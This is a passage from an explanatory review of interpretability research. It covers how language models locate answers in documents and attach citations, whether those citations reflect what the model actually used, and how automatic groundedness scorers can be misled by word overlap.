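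We could distinguish these possibilities by testing the model on a version of document (c), which says that Mara Voss opened the Orrin Bridge. For Uganda, this version could be "Kampala is the pride of Uganda," which keeps both names and the word order but doesn't state that Kampala is the capital. In the table below, the model answers "Kampala" each time, and the last column shows what a model should do if it cites only documents that support its answer.

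| Document | Names Uganda | Names Kampala | Should cite |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kampala is the capital of Uganda. | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Lima is the capital of Peru. | No | No | No |
| Kampala is the pride of Uganda. | Yes | Yes | No |
| Lima is the capital of Uganda. | Yes | No | No |
| Kampala is the capital of Peru. | No | Yes | No |

The published experiment used only the kinds of document in the first two rows. Researchers could begin by looking only at the outputs. If the model cited the sentence about pride as readily as the one about the capital, it would be ignoring the relation, and the case for name matching would be much stronger. If it cited only the sentence about the capital, some part of the model must respond to the relation. Researchers could then locate that part by patching between the two runs, since they would differ only in the relation.

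Researchers could test the value at the question's "Uganda" separately by copying it from the run about pride into the run about Peru. If this moved the model towards citing as much as the value from the supporting document did, the value would probably carry just the repeated name. If it moved the model less, the value would also carry some information about the relation. It is quite possible that the two documents are interchangeable in the early layers but not in layers 10 to 20. That would mean the model first finds the entity and then checks the document's information about it.

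The two false sentences at the bottom of the table test how the answer affects the model's decision to cite. A model that reads "Lima is the capital of Uganda" might answer "Lima", so researchers would need to supply the answer "Kampala" in the prompt and examine only what the model writes next. If the model then cited the document, it would be judging whether the document is about the right subject, without comparing it with the answer. A model that cited "Kampala is the capital of Peru" would be looking for the name in the answer, as in the planting experiments.

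The instructions would also need to change. The original prompt asked the model to use and cite a document that "contains relevant information". A sentence praising Kampala is arguably relevant to a question about Uganda, so a model that cited it might only be interpreting the instruction loosely. Asking the model to cite a document only if the document states the answer would rule out that explanation. The test should also vary the relations, as any near-miss test should.

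Existing results on outputs give only a rough idea of what such a test would find. The planting rates Khan and Bhuyan measured in Qwen models seem low for models that cite based on names alone. But their one-citation rule may have lowered the rates, and nobody has shown that Qwen and Llama attach citations in the same way.

### Stated limits and later work

Van Dort and Heuss list several limits of their study. They studied one model with 8 billion parameters and identified its components using prompts that contained one short document. Patching located sites that matter but not the connections between them. Their account of information passing from the document's "Uganda" to the question's "Uganda" and then to the middle layers is therefore a plausible reconstruction that they did not test directly.

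Path patching could test it. This variant lets a patched value affect only one chosen later component. Suppose that disrupting an early head weakens the citation. Heimersheim and Nanda explain that the head may act through L15H8, for example, or may affect the output directly while L15H8 uses its signal to strengthen or weaken that effect. Ordinary patching gives the same result in both cases, but path patching distinguishes them.

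To judge faithfulness, we most need a map of how the same model produces its answers, because without one we can't tell how much the answering and citing components overlap. *The Atlas of In-Context Learning* (2025) provides some of the material by sorting attention heads in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct into those that supply stored knowledge and those that process information in the prompt. A natural next step would be to compare those heads with the citation components. Very little overlap would make it more plausible that answering and citing are separate processes, though a large overlap would not prove that a given citation was faithful.

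The findings may not carry over to other models, even close relatives. *FACTUM*, a study of citations in long generated reports, measured how strongly attention heads and MLP layers contributed to the output and how closely their contributions were aligned. Correct citations went with higher alignment in Llama-3.2-3B but lower alignment in Llama-3.1-8B, so a detector built on the pattern in one model could get the other backwards. Correct citations also went with a stronger contribution from the model's stored knowledge, so heavy use of memory is not in itself a sign of an incorrect citation, though it may still be a sign of an unfaithful one.

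As of early October 2026, no one appears to have published a replication of the patching study or a version of it with near-miss documents. The closest later work is Khan and Bhuyan's planting experiment, which examined only outputs.

Another approach takes citations from the model's attention instead of asking the model to write them. *Reading Citations from Attention*, an anonymous conference submission, does this with a single attention head. The method uses 200 sample questions to pick a head that tends to attend to the source sentence closest in meaning to what the model is writing. The model then answers without being told to cite. For each clause of the answer, the method adds up the head's attention to each source sentence and cites the sentences that received the most.

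If the attention is too spread out, the method gives no citation. It measures the spread by entropy, scaled so that 0 means all the attention is on one sentence and 1 means it is equal across all of them. It then subtracts the entropy from the largest attention share and cites only if the result is above −0.7. With four source sentences and attention shares of 70%, 10%, 10% and 10%, the result is about 0.70 − 0.68 = 0.02, so the method cites the first sentence. With equal shares, the result is 0.25 − 1 = −0.75, so it gives no citation.

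*Reading Citations from Attention* takes citations from an attention head, which removes the separate decision about whether to write a bracket and ties the citation to something the model did while answering. It reports scores of 82.7 to 86.4 out of 100 on LongBench-Cite, a test of citations in long documents, higher than those of models that wrote their own citations. But a GPT-4o judge scored the citations on whether the cited text supported the answer, not on whether it influenced the answer. The head was also chosen for pointing at supporting sentences, which usually name the entity in question, so a head that found those sentences by matching names could be chosen and still score well.

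## How models find and copy the answer from a document

Van Dort and Heuss traced what makes Llama attach a citation, but not how it produces the answer "Kampala". Other researchers have studied how models take an answer from a text, often by copying internal values from one run to another, as in activation patching. They found that models search by name but also use other cues. Most of their experiments cannot show whether a model also checks the relation, because each text contains only one relation.

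*Late Attention Layers Alone Can Copy Entity Tokens* (He, Liu and colleagues, 2026) summarises two kinds of attention head that come up repeatedly in this work. An induction head matches a repeated run of words and makes the word that followed it the first time more likely. If a document contains "The designer of the Orrin Bridge was Mara Voss" and the reply begins "The designer of the Orrin Bridge was", an induction head makes "Mara" more likely. A head that matched only the last few words would do the same if the document instead said "The first person to cross the Orrin Bridge was Mara Voss", so an induction head can behave much like the matcher. A name-mover head copies a name that earlier heads have helped to select, such as "Mary" in the sentence about John, Mary and the book. Finding a name-mover head therefore shows how the name reached the output, but not why that name was selected.

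### Position, name and pointer

To answer from a text that mentions several things, a model has to track which ones belong together. *How do language models bind entities in context?* (Feng and Steinhardt, 2024) calls this binding. Given "a green square and a blue circle", the models in that study marked each shape and its colour with related internal vectors, called binding IDs.

Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025), in *Mixing Mechanisms*, studied how a model then retrieves one of the items. Suppose the text is "Ann loves ale, Joe loves jam, Pete loves pie, and Tim loves tea", and the question is what Tim loves. The model could find "tea" in three ways:

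- By position: Tim is in the fourth clause, so the model takes the food or drink from the fourth clause.
- By name, which the paper calls lexical retrieval: the model takes the item from the clause that contains "Tim".
- By pointer, which the paper calls reflexive retrieval: the model has already located the answer and carries a reference to the word "tea" itself.

All three give the same answer, so the researchers used a second text to make their answers differ. The second text is "Joe loves ale, Ann loves pie, Pete loves jam, and Tim loves tea", and the question is what Ann loves. They took the internal value at the last token of this prompt, just before the model retrieves its answer, and copied it into the first run.

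| What the copied value carries | Answer in the first run |
|---|---|
| The position, second | jam |
| The name "Ann" | ale |
| A pointer to "pie" | pie |
| Nothing that the model uses | tea |

The pointer is useful because of word order. A token's internal value can draw only on earlier words, so in "Tim loves tea" the value at "tea" can include information about Tim, but the value at "Tim" can't include information about tea. To answer "What does Tim love?", the model can search for an item marked with "Tim". It can't answer "Who loves tea?" the same way, because "Tim" has no mark for "tea". Instead, the model can store a pointer to "Tim" at the word "tea", retrieve it when "tea" recurs in the question, and follow it back to "Tim".

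On this account, how a model finds the designer of the Orrin Bridge depends on word order. In "Mara Voss designed the Orrin Bridge", the answer comes before the bridge, so the model needs a pointer. In "The Orrin Bridge is the work of Mara Voss", the bridge comes first, so the model can search for it by name.

The first swap could not distinguish a pointer to "pie" from the answer "pie" itself. Gur-Arieh and colleagues therefore changed the second text so that Ann loved cod, which the first text never mentions. Copying the value did not make the model answer "cod", as one would expect if the value carried a pointer that had nothing to point to in the first text. When they copied the value from one layer later, after the model had retrieved the answer, the model did answer "cod".

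They ran these swaps on nine open models of 2 to 72 billion parameters, from the Gemma, Qwen and Llama families, using lists of up to 20 clauses. Position controlled the answer almost completely when it indicated the first or last clause. In the middle of the list it accounted for only about 20% of answers, and many of the others came from clauses near the one it indicated. Names and pointers were more precise there. The models relied more on the pointer when the answer came first in its clause, and more on the name when the answer came last.

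These errors come from runs in which the researchers made the cues conflict. In their slides on the same work, *How LMs Use Pointers to Bind and Retrieve Entities*, they report that accuracy on ordinary prompts stayed above 98% as the number of clauses grew, although the models relied less on position.

### How much each cue contributes

Gur-Arieh and colleagues summarised the combination in a formula that gives each clause i a score:

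score(i) = w_pos × N(i; p, σ²) + w_name × [i = n] + w_pointer × [i = r]

p, n and r are the clauses indicated by position, name and pointer, and each square bracket equals 1 if the statement inside it is true and 0 otherwise. N is a bell curve centred on p, so it also raises the scores of clauses near p. In the swap above, p is 2, n is 1 and r is 3. The score for "jam" includes the curve's peak value, while the scores for "ale" and "pie" each include a bonus plus a smaller value from the curve. The weights for name and pointer vary with the clause, and the curve's width σ varies with p. The researchers estimated these values from the results of their swaps.

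They then compared the formula's predictions with the model's actual probabilities, using a similarity score on which 1 means that the two are identical. These are the results for Gemma 2 2B on a task about musicians, with three items in each clause:

| Cues in the formula | Answer first in clause | Answer in middle | Answer last |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three | 0.95 | 0.96 | 0.94 |
| No name | 0.94 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
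| No pointer | 0.69 | 0.87 | 0.92 |
| No position | 0.67 | 0.68 | 0.67 |
| Position only, as a curve | 0.69 | 0.84 | 0.74 |
| Position only, one exact clause | 0.42 | 0.46 | 0.45 |
| None (all clauses equally likely) | 0.44 | 0.57 | 0.49 |

In its main comparison, the paper reports 95% agreement for the full formula and 44% for position alone. These percentages are average similarity scores, not the share of answers predicted correctly. The 44% is for a version in which position picks out exactly one clause. When position can spread over neighbouring clauses, its score rises to between 69% and 84%. The name and the pointer still improve the fit, but by less than the gap between 44% and 95%.

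When the researchers lengthened the text to as many as 10,000 tokens by putting filler sentences between the clauses, the name had less influence and position became less precise. Gur-Arieh and colleagues suggest that this could help explain why models tend to miss information in the middle of long documents. If so, a model might give the designer of a neighbouring bridge because it confused two statements, not because it ignored the word "designed". An evaluator can test for this by placing a near-miss document among several similar ones and checking which one the wrong answer comes from.

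None of this shows whether the models check relations. Everyone in the example loves something, so a model that ignored "loves" would do just as well. The same is true of all ten of the paper's tasks. Two of them vary the wording, but "is stored in box A" and "ended up in box A" put the object in the same place. Some questions require the model to choose between two items in a clause, such as a musician's instrument and style of music, but it could do this by type alone.

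### What the question's "Uganda" may carry

To explain the citation results, Van Dort and Heuss proposed that the value at the question's "Uganda" carries a flag for a repeated name. Another possible explanation is that this value carries a pointer to "Kampala", since Gur-Arieh and colleagues found that models rely on pointers when the answer comes before the entity, as in "Kampala is the capital of Uganda".

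Gur-Arieh and colleagues also tested how much such a route can matter. When the answer came before the named entity in the text, as for "What is in Box Q?", they reduced accuracy to 6% by blocking attention, in a few layers, from the question's "Q" to the "Q" in the text and the token after it. When the answer came after the named entity, accuracy was still 90% when they blocked attention from the question's name to all entities in the text at every layer.

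So the repeated name was essential in one word order and nearly dispensable in the other, at least as a route from the document to the question's name. If the value at "Uganda" carries a pointer, that value should matter less when the document says "The capital of Uganda is Kampala". Van Dort and Heuss analysed only one sentence template, so their results don't show whether it matters less. Such a pointer would also complicate their suggestion that citing is separate from answering, because the same internal value could contribute to both.

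### Answers from the document and answers from memory

Basu, Morariu and colleagues (2025), in *On Mechanistic Circuits for Extractive Question-Answering*, used more natural passages, in which the answer is a word or phrase that the model can copy. In three open models (Vicuna-7B, Llama-3-8B and the smaller Phi-3), they looked for the components that carry these answers and the components that carry answers from memory, then compared the two sets.

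Researchers made two versions of each of 1,000 factual passages. To get answers from the document, they replaced the true answer with a similar one. For example, one passage placed the Vinson Massif, Antarctica's highest mountain, in Africa. To get answers from memory, they replaced the true answer with something meaningless, such as a dash. They then used path patching to isolate each component's direct effect on the output, copying in values from a run with an unrelated subject and answer and measuring how far the probability of the model's original answer fell.

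Disrupting about ten attention heads reduced the average probability of an answer from the document to below 5%, while a large effect on answers from memory required disrupting more than 30. MLP layers mattered more for answers from memory, though in Llama-3-8B the last MLP layer also strongly affected answers from the document. Disabling the heads involved in answering from the document reduced accuracy on three standard datasets more than disabling random components did, so the result was not limited to the constructed passages.

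The two sets of heads overlap noticeably, although Basu and colleagues describe the overlap as low. Of the 14 heads they list for document answers in each model, 3 also appear in the memory list for Vicuna, 4 for Phi-3 and 6 for Llama-3-8B. One head in Llama's last layer ranks third for document answers and first for memory. Activity in a head from the document list is therefore not enough to show where an answer came from.

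The researchers also tried to make the models answer from the passage instead of from memory. When they multiplied attention to the answer's position in the passage by ten, in the three most important attention layers, the models took the answer from the passage in 92% of cases. When they switched off the MLP layers most involved in memory, the models did so in 68%.

In the published examples of memory passages, a dash takes the place of the answer, as in Beats Music "was acquired by —". For such items, switching to the document meant producing the dash. The 92% therefore shows that attention can control copying, even when the copied token doesn't answer the question. It doesn't show that the models would have switched as readily to a plausible false answer, and it doesn't measure how often they copy without checking when nobody has increased their attention.

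### Attention to an answer the model did not use

Some of the document heads concentrated their attention on the answer in the passage. Basu and colleagues used one such head in each model to build a citation method, ATTNATTRIB. For each token of the answer, it finds the span of the document that the head attended to most, then ranks these spans and returns the top few as sources, without running the model again. On several datasets, it identified the annotated source better than asking the model for a source or picking the sentence most similar to the answer. It did less well when a question required several facts. With Llama-3-8B, F1 fell from 0.59 for questions that needed one step to 0.43 for those that needed five.

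In two published examples, the answer ("Russia" in one, "Gujarat" in the other) occurs several times in the document, and the head picked out the occurrence that supported the answer. The head therefore seems to respond to more than the word itself. It may respond to the relation, though nearby words from the question could have the same effect.

However, the head also attended strongly to where the answer should be when the model answered from memory. If a passage gave the Vinson Massif's location as a dash and the model answered "Antarctica", the head could still attend to the dash. Basu and colleagues made use of this by adding the passages the head attended to back into the prompt, which raised accuracy by up to 9%. But it also means the head's attention can't show by itself that an answer is grounded, because a model can attend to the right place in a document and still take its answer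 from elsewhere.

The same problem affects *Reading Citations from Attention*, which also relies on one attention head. If Llama has memorized that Mara Voss designed the Orrin Bridge, the head may still point to the sentence that says so, and the citation will look faithful. To find out whether the model used the sentence, an evaluator has to intervene, for instance by deleting the sentence or blocking attention to it, and check whether the answer becomes less likely. As with the deletion tests, an unchanged answer may only mean that the model could have answered from memory.

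### Where copying happens

In a September 2026 study, He and colleagues asked which layers copy a name when the model has to repeat it. They put 100 names of well-known people into five short prompts and ran them on Qwen3-8B-Base, which has 36 layers. One prompt gives the person's name, such as Einstein, and asks for it.

They invented two procedures for this. The first, "genie-in-a-bottle", gives the model access to the name only within a chosen window of layers:

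1. Run the prompt with the name up to the start of the window, and save the internal value at the name.
2. Put that value into a prompt with a different word in place of the name, run the model through the window, and save the value at the last token.
3. Put the second value into a fresh run without the name, and let the model finish.

If the model still gives the name, the layers in that window were enough to extract it. The second procedure, "attention lobotomy", removes what one token receives from another while leaving its attention to all other tokens unchanged.

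No window of layers in the first half of the model recovered the name, but the best 12-layer windows in the second half almost fully recovered it. Success peaked around layer 20, fell around layer 24 and rose again near the end. This pattern suggests two separate groups of copying layers. Removing access to the name in those groups also caused the most failures, so the layers were necessary as well as sufficient. The sufficiency test covered only single-token names in four of the prompts and counted other names for the same person as correct.

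The other words in the prompt also mattered. When He and colleagues stopped them from attending to the name, the model could still attend to it directly, but almost half its answers were a different form of the name, such as "George" for "Orwell". When one prompt asked for the only person in a list of four items, the model answered "Mouse" instead of "Nobel". Restoring the last token's attention to the name fixed nearly all failures of this latter kind. The other words therefore helped the model attend to the name, but they mostly did not store it, because the model rarely recovered the name when the last token could read only those words.

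A model can use both the document and its memory in a single answer, as it did when it answered "George". The document identified the person, but "George" must have come from training, because the prompt contained only "Orwell". The model could not recall a first name this way for an invented person such as Mara Voss.

The study shows where copying happens more precisely than it explains how the model selects what to copy. Each prompt contains only one person's name, so a model could answer correctly by copying that name regardless of the rest of the sentence. Because copying happens in late layers, a model could check the relation in the many layers before them, but these prompts can be answered correctly without that check.

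### Choosing between entities

The closest recent evidence that selection can depend on more than names comes from a study of pronouns. In *A Circuit for Plural Reference*, Dang, Nouwen and Poesio (2026) gave Qwen3-1.7B 300 sentences such as "When John saw Mary and her sister, he waved at", which it tended to continue with "them". They compared these with 300 sentences in which Mary had a bike instead of a sister, so that "her" was the better continuation.

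Dang and colleagues found three groups of heads by patching and by examining attention. A head in layer 13 connects pronouns with earlier mentions, such as "her" with "Mary", and accounted for about 25% of the effect. A head in layer 17 attends to the words that make up a possible group. Two heads in layer 23 attend to the entities that the next pronoun will refer to, and the researchers compare these two with name-mover heads.

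Attention from the last token depended on the kind of entity and on the word joining two entities. It covered both Mary and her sister, but fell mostly on Mary when the second entity was a bike. When "with" replaced "and", the head in layer 17 put almost no attention on the second entity, even though the same people were present. A rule based only on names could not produce this difference, so small words between entities can affect which ones a model selects.

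The more the layer 23 heads attended to the second entity relative to the first, the more the model preferred "them", with correlations of 0.78 and 0.77. These correlations combine both kinds of sentence, so they may partly reflect the difference between a sister and a bike rather than variation within each kind. The patching results are stronger evidence that the heads affect the choice. But the task was to predict a pronoun rather than answer a question, and choosing between "and" and "with" is easier than establishing who designed a bridge.

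The layer 13 head connects "her" with "Mary", which is coreference resolution rather than entity matching. A head like this could help a model connect "it" with the bridge in a document that says "The Orrin Bridge opened in spring. Ilan Reck designed it."

### When matching is part of reading

One could object that entity matching isn't a fault. To learn who designed the Orrin Bridge, a reader must first find the bridge in the document, and matching the name is usually the quickest way. Evidence that a model matches names would then be evidence that it does the first part of reading, much as a person does when searching a page for a name.

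The objection is right about matching, but it doesn't show that the model's answers are grounded in the document. The matcher also finds the correct bridge, but it goes wrong because no later step checks whether the person it returns designed the bridge or opened it. Matching is shallow only when such a check is missing, so finding a name-matching component in a model doesn't show whether its answers are grounded.

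A model could also check the relation while it matches the entity, rather than afterward. For example, it could combine "designed" and "Orrin Bridge" while processing the question and search for both at once. The relation only has to affect the answer at some point, so researchers looking for a separate checking stage could miss a model that works this way.

Researchers could adapt the swaps used by Gur-Arieh and colleagues to look for it. The first text would be "Voss designed the Orrin Bridge, Reck opened it, Lund repainted it and Hale paid for it", and the question would be who paid for the bridge. The second would be "Reck opened the Orrin Bridge, Lund designed it, Voss repainted it and Hale paid for it", and the question would be who designed the bridge. As before, researchers would copy the value at the last token from the second run into the first.

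| What the copied value carries | Answer in the first run |
|---|---|
| The position, second | Reck |
| The relation "designed" | Voss |
| A pointer to "Lund" | Lund |
| Nothing that the model uses | Hale |

The bridge's name fits all four people equally well, so the model cannot find the answer by matching the name alone. If it answers the unaltered questions correctly, and still does when the order changes, it must be using the verbs. If it answers "Voss" after the swap, that would mean it carried the relation forward and searched the first text with it. "Reck" or "Lund" would mean it had already used the relation and passed on only the result. Writing "drew up the plans for" in one text and "designed" in the other would show whether the model matched a meaning or just a word.

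A check should also be able to prevent an answer. Researchers could test this by patching between "Mara Voss designed the Orrin Bridge" and "Mara Voss opened the Orrin Bridge", as with the sentences about Kampala. Copying the right value from the second run into the first should make the model abstain, and copying it from the first into the second should make the model answer. The same component should also respond to other relations but not to a change of names. Otherwise, it may only detect the word "designed".

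*Detecting (Un)answerability in Large Language Models with Linear Directions* (2025) identifies a direction in a model's internal values that separates answerable from unanswerable questions. Pushing the values along that direction made the model abstain. But a question can be unanswerable because the document describes another bridge, or because it describes the right bridge without naming its designer. A name match could detect the first case, so the direction would be evidence that the model checks the relation only if it also responds to the second.

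Such a signal can be easy to read from a model's internal values without having much control over its answers. In *Perfect Detection, Failed Control* (2026), internal values separated real entities from invented ones perfectly, but pushing the model along the direction that best separated them made it refuse less often and fabricate more. A direction the researchers chose by hand worked better, reducing fabricated answers about 100 invented entities from about 70% to 40%.

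The models in *MisleadQA* showed something similar in their outputs when they answered from passages they had separately judged inapplicable. The signal counts as a check only if it changes the answer.

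## Scoring groundedness automatically, and where overlap misleads the score

Tracing attention heads is too slow for grading thousands of answers, and people who check answers by eye accept many wrong ones, as Lamm and colleagues' raters did. Most evaluators therefore use an automatic score that compares a model's answer with the text it cites. This score measures citation correctness, but comparing two finished texts can't establish that one caused the other. The matcher gets full marks when it answers "Mara Voss" and cites the sentence that says she designed the Orrin Bridge, and so does a model that remembered her name and found the sentence afterwards.

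A groundedness scorer should at least detect when entity matching produces a wrong citation, for example when a system cites "Mara Voss opened the Orrin Bridge" for the claim that she designed it. To do that, the scorer has to check the relation between the names. If it accepts any passage with the right names, it will make the same mistake as the matcher, and the error won't appear in the results.

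### Entailment models and model judges

An entailment model takes the cited text and the model's statement, and estimates the probability that the statement follows from the text. The evaluator chooses a cut-off, such as 0.5. Mody (2026), in *The Attribution-Compression Frontier in Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, turns these judgements into two widely used scores:

- Citation recall is the share of statements that follow from their cited sources taken together.
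- Citation precision is the share of citations that contribute something. A citation counts if the cited sources together entail the statement and, in addition, this source either entails it alone or is one the others can't do without.

Suppose a model writes "Mara Voss designed the Orrin Bridge, which opened in 1931" and cites three documents. The first says that Voss designed the bridge, the second that it opened in 1931, and the third that Voss kept bees. Together they entail the statement, so recall is 1. Removing either of the first two breaks the entailment, but removing the third does not, so precision is 2/3. If the model had cited only the first document, both scores would be 0, although that document supports half the statement.

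Small differences in the scoring rules can change the scores. An earlier version of Mody's code gave credit to a source that entailed the statement on its own, even when the entailment model's output was that the combined sources did not entail it. Correcting this lowered precision on one dataset from 0.56 to 0.51, although the answers had not changed.

A model judge is a language model with written grading instructions, which can rule out some shortcuts. In *Verifiable by Construction* (2026), which concerns clinical answers, the judge may use only the quoted guideline as evidence, and must decide whether a faulty claim overstates the quote or adds something to it. Under the judge's instructions in *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026), a passage about a different thing with the same name is irrelevant. That rule would cover the two Senator Grundys, but not a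 passage about the right bridge that states the wrong relation. Instructions also don't show whether the judge followed them.

It helps to ask about relevance and support separately, because a single score for "a good source" could blur the two. *Do You Need a Frontier Model as a Citation Verifier?* (2026) gives the example of a claim that a Taylor series is a finite sum, cited to a calculus textbook. The textbook is relevant because it covers Taylor series, but it doesn't support the claim because it defines them as infinite sums.

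### Matching quotations

Some systems have to back each claim with a word-for-word quotation, which a program can look up. *ResearchQA* (Imran and Solanky, 2026) does this with questions about scientific papers. Its program cleans up the stray spaces and hyphens left by PDF text extraction, then checks whether each quotation occurs in the paper.

They rejected a looser check, which would have tested whether the quotation was similar in meaning to the paper, because an invented quotation on the right topic could pass. They also left out ROUGE and BERTScore, two common measures of how closely an answer resembles a reference answer, because they both reward surface overlap. A model judge had been no better at measuring groundedness. Without the paper in its prompt, it gave every system 5 out of 5.

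Exact matching shows that a quotation is real, but not that it supports the claim. The matcher could answer that Mara Voss designed the bridge, quote "Mara Voss opened the Orrin Bridge" and pass. The same gap affects ResearchQA's score for questions with false premises. A model gets full credit if it refuses to answer or if all its quotations are genuine, so it could accept the false premise, quote a real but irrelevant sentence and still get full credit. An earlier, stricter version of the rule gave scores about 65 points lower for the same behaviour. Another ResearchQA score compares quotations with a list of acceptable passages and could catch the matcher here, but a language model compiled the list and no human annotators have validated it.

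Counting shared words without requiring a quotation is worse, because a faithful paraphrase can share few words with the source and be mistaken for a fabrication. *Beyond Binary Detection* (2026) measured the share of word sequences in answers to financial questions that also occurred in the source. The median was 0.545 for faithful answers and 0.338 for hallucinated ones, but the 25th percentile was lower for faithful answers (0.150) than for hallucinated ones (0.241).

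A hallucinated value can also look as if it was quoted from the source. In *Actionable Hallucination Detection* (2026), models filled in the settings of software tools from a conversation with a user. In one test set, 73.2% of the grounded values appeared in the conversation, but so did 51.1% of the hallucinated ones, often because the model had taken them from an unrelated part. In those cases the string had a different role in the conversation, as Mara Voss's name does in the sentence about the opening.

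### Splitting the results by shared words

One way to check whether a result depends on overlap is to group the test items by word overlap and score each group separately. *Evaluating and Guarding Citation Faithfulness in Agentic Scientific Synthesis* (Goo, Kim et al., 2026) does this with 1,375 questions about research papers. The task was to find the passage that human annotators had marked as supporting an answer. The table compares BM25, which ranks passages by shared words, with Gemma-4-26B, the best of the four language models tested. Each figure is the share of items for which the right passage came first.

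| Overlap between answer and right passage | Items | BM25 | Gemma-4-26B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Upper half | 687 | 0.886 | 0.886 |
| Lower half | 688 | 0.494 | 0.635 |
| Lowest quarter | 344 | 0.299 | 0.529 |
| All items | 1,375 | 0.690 | 0.761 |

Gemma's overall lead of 0.07 over the word-counting program, shown in the last row, comes entirely from the lower half, where it leads by 0.14, with no lead in the upper half. Most of the lower-half lead comes from the lowest quarter, where it is 0.23, compared with about 0.05 in the quarter above.

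The pooled score therefore depends on the mix of items. If nine in ten items had come from the upper half, BM25 would have scored about 0.85 and Gemma about 0.86, and the test would barely have distinguished them. A test set that annotators wrote from the documents can easily have such a mix.

High-overlap items can't be used to distinguish counting shared words from careful reading, because either would work well on them. The tie in the upper half therefore doesn't show that Gemma was counting words there. On the remaining items, the split shows that Gemma used something other than shared words, but that could have been topic or similar meaning rather than the relation.

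Every item in this test also has a right passage to find. Low overlap makes that passage harder to find by matching, but nothing in the test punishes a program for accepting a passage that shares the words and doesn't support the answer. A common measure of overlap, the Jaccard score, shows the problem. It divides the number of distinct words that two texts share by the number of distinct words in both together. These are the scores of three passages for the claim "Mara Voss designed the Orrin Bridge":

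| Passage | Jaccard score | Supports the claim |
|---|---|---|
| Mara Voss never designed the Orrin Bridge. | 6/7 = 0.86 | No |
| Mara Voss opened the Orrin Bridge. | 5/7 = 0.71 | No |
| Mara Voss drew up the plans for the Orrin Bridge. | 5/10 = 0.50 | Yes |

The contradiction scores highest and the only supporting passage scores lowest. Real data is less extreme, but the score still barely separates supporting passages from refuting ones. On SciFact, a set of scientific claims with human labels, Goo and colleagues found an average score of 0.064 for supporting passages and 0.055 for refuting ones. They therefore use BM25 only to propose an alternative source, and an entailment-style checker decides whether that source supports the claim.

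Before trusting any test of a scorer, an evaluator should check how well word overlap alone does on it. *SEA-NLI* (2026), an entailment dataset about Southeast Asian cultures, reports a baseline that labelled the pairs with the most shared words as entailment, the middle group as contradiction and the rest as neutral. It got 54% right on the normal set and 40% on the hard set. A score of 55% on the normal set would therefore be very little evidence that a scorer does more than count shared words.

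### Whether the scorers rely on overlap themselves

Word overlap has misled entailment models before. In *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019) suspected that the models of the time treated a sentence as following from any text that contained its words. They wrote test pairs, called HANS, in which that rule fails. For example, "The doctor was paid by the actor" contains every word of "The doctor paid the actor" but doesn't entail it.

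The four models tested on HANS did well on the standard test, MNLI. On HANS pairs where the second sentence reused words from the first but did not follow from it, most scores were below 10%, when guessing would give 50%. BERT, the strongest model, got 0% on pairs that swapped the two people, such as "The judge called the lawyer" and "The lawyer called the judge". The training data probably contributed, since MNLI had 2,158 examples that fitted the rule that a sentence entails any other sentence made from its words, and only 261 that broke it.

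Ordinary training still produces the flaw. In *UNMASK* (2026), a BERT model trained on MNLI scored 84.6% on the standard test but 9.5% on the HANS overlap pairs. The paper's correction raised the HANS score to 54.3%, though results varied widely between runs. BERT is an old model, but the entailment models that Mody and Goo and colleagues used as scorers were also trained partly on MNLI.

Newer scorers are better, though not reliably. *Do LLM Attribution Metrics Transfer?* (Ding, Nannapaneni and De la Cruz Weinstein, 2026) compared eight of them with human labels. Each figure below is the chance that a scorer ranks a random supported statement above a random unsupported one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. MiniCheck is a model built to check statements against documents.

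| Scorer | AttributedQA (short claims) | LFQA (long answers) | VitaminC (short edited claims) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared words | 0.634 | 0.802 | 0.619 |
| BERTScore | 0.692 | 0.909 | 0.596 |
| Entailment model trained on MNLI | 0.904 | 0.531 | 0.811 |
| MiniCheck | 0.884 | 0.852 | 0.810 |

On LFQA, counting shared words outperformed the entailment model by a wide margin. An evaluator who used that dataset to choose a scorer would pick BERTScore, which does little better than guessing on VitaminC, probably because a small edit can reverse a claim while leaving most of its words in place. A good result on one dataset may only mean that the supported answers there happened to share more words with their sources than the unsupported ones did.

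Ding and colleagues also tested the scorers by mixing the passages behind an answer with five passages from other questions, chosen for sharing the most words with it. Word overlap ranked one of the wrong passages first in 22.5% of cases, a measure of similar meaning did so in 6.6%, and an entailment model in 41.5%. The entailment model's high error rate isn't good evidence that it relied on word overlap, because the answers combined facts from several passages, so often no single passage entailed the sentence. On another dataset, the same model chose correctly 95.2% of the time. The measure of similar meaning had a low error rate, but only against passages from other questions. A wrong passage on the same topic would be harder to reject, which was the objection in *ResearchQA*.

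The clearest recent evidence about model judges comes from *Is this Citation on Point?* (2026), which replaced correct page references in legal texts with wrong ones and asked models to spot them. The models easily detected pages from a different case, but across 13 model settings they caught between 36.5% and 60.6% of wrong pages from the same case. The paper attributes the misses to models accepting a page because its topic fits, without checking for the exact proposition. A few of the misses may be defensible, if the substituted page made the same point.

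The share of wrong pages a model catches means little without its false alarm rate. GPT-4o-mini caught 59.5% of the wrong pages but also flagged 43.7% of the correct ones. Claude Opus 4.6 caught only 36.5% and wrongly flagged 4.1%. GPT-5.4 with extended reasoning had a better balance than either, wrongly flagging 13.1% of correct pages, but it still caught only 59.8% of the wrong ones.

Goo and colleagues measured the same weakness in their own checker. They set its cut-off to catch 90% of unsupported citations, using other passages from the same paper as the unsupported examples. At that cut-off, it caught only 37% of 71 human-labelled pairs in which the passage was on topic but contradicted the claim. Raising the cut-off brought the catch rate back to 90%, but the checker would then have flagged about 46% of a working system's citations. A scorer's published accuracy may therefore be based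 on unsupported examples that are much easier to catch than the errors a name-matching model makes.

Too little overlap can also cause errors. *Metaphor and Large Language Models* (2025) found that language models tended to judge entailment less accurately when two sentences shared fewer words, though those sentences were often longer too. A scorer with that tendency would undervalue an answer that was based on a careful reading of the document but worded differently.

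### Judges that already know the answer

A judge can also make the memory error it is supposed to detect. Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *Judging Against the Reference*, had 13 models grade answers against a reference answer. They then replaced the reference with a different name and paired it with an answer that agreed with it, so the judge only had to check that the two matched.

GPT-4o's accuracy in judging answers to science questions fell from 98.5% to 49.8% when a random answer of the same type replaced the reference. Half the answers were correct, so this is no better than guessing. In most of the errors, the judge rejected an answer that agreed with the reference. The drop almost disappeared when the swapped reference matched the judge's own answer, so the judges could follow the procedure and failed mainly when it conflicted with their knowledge.

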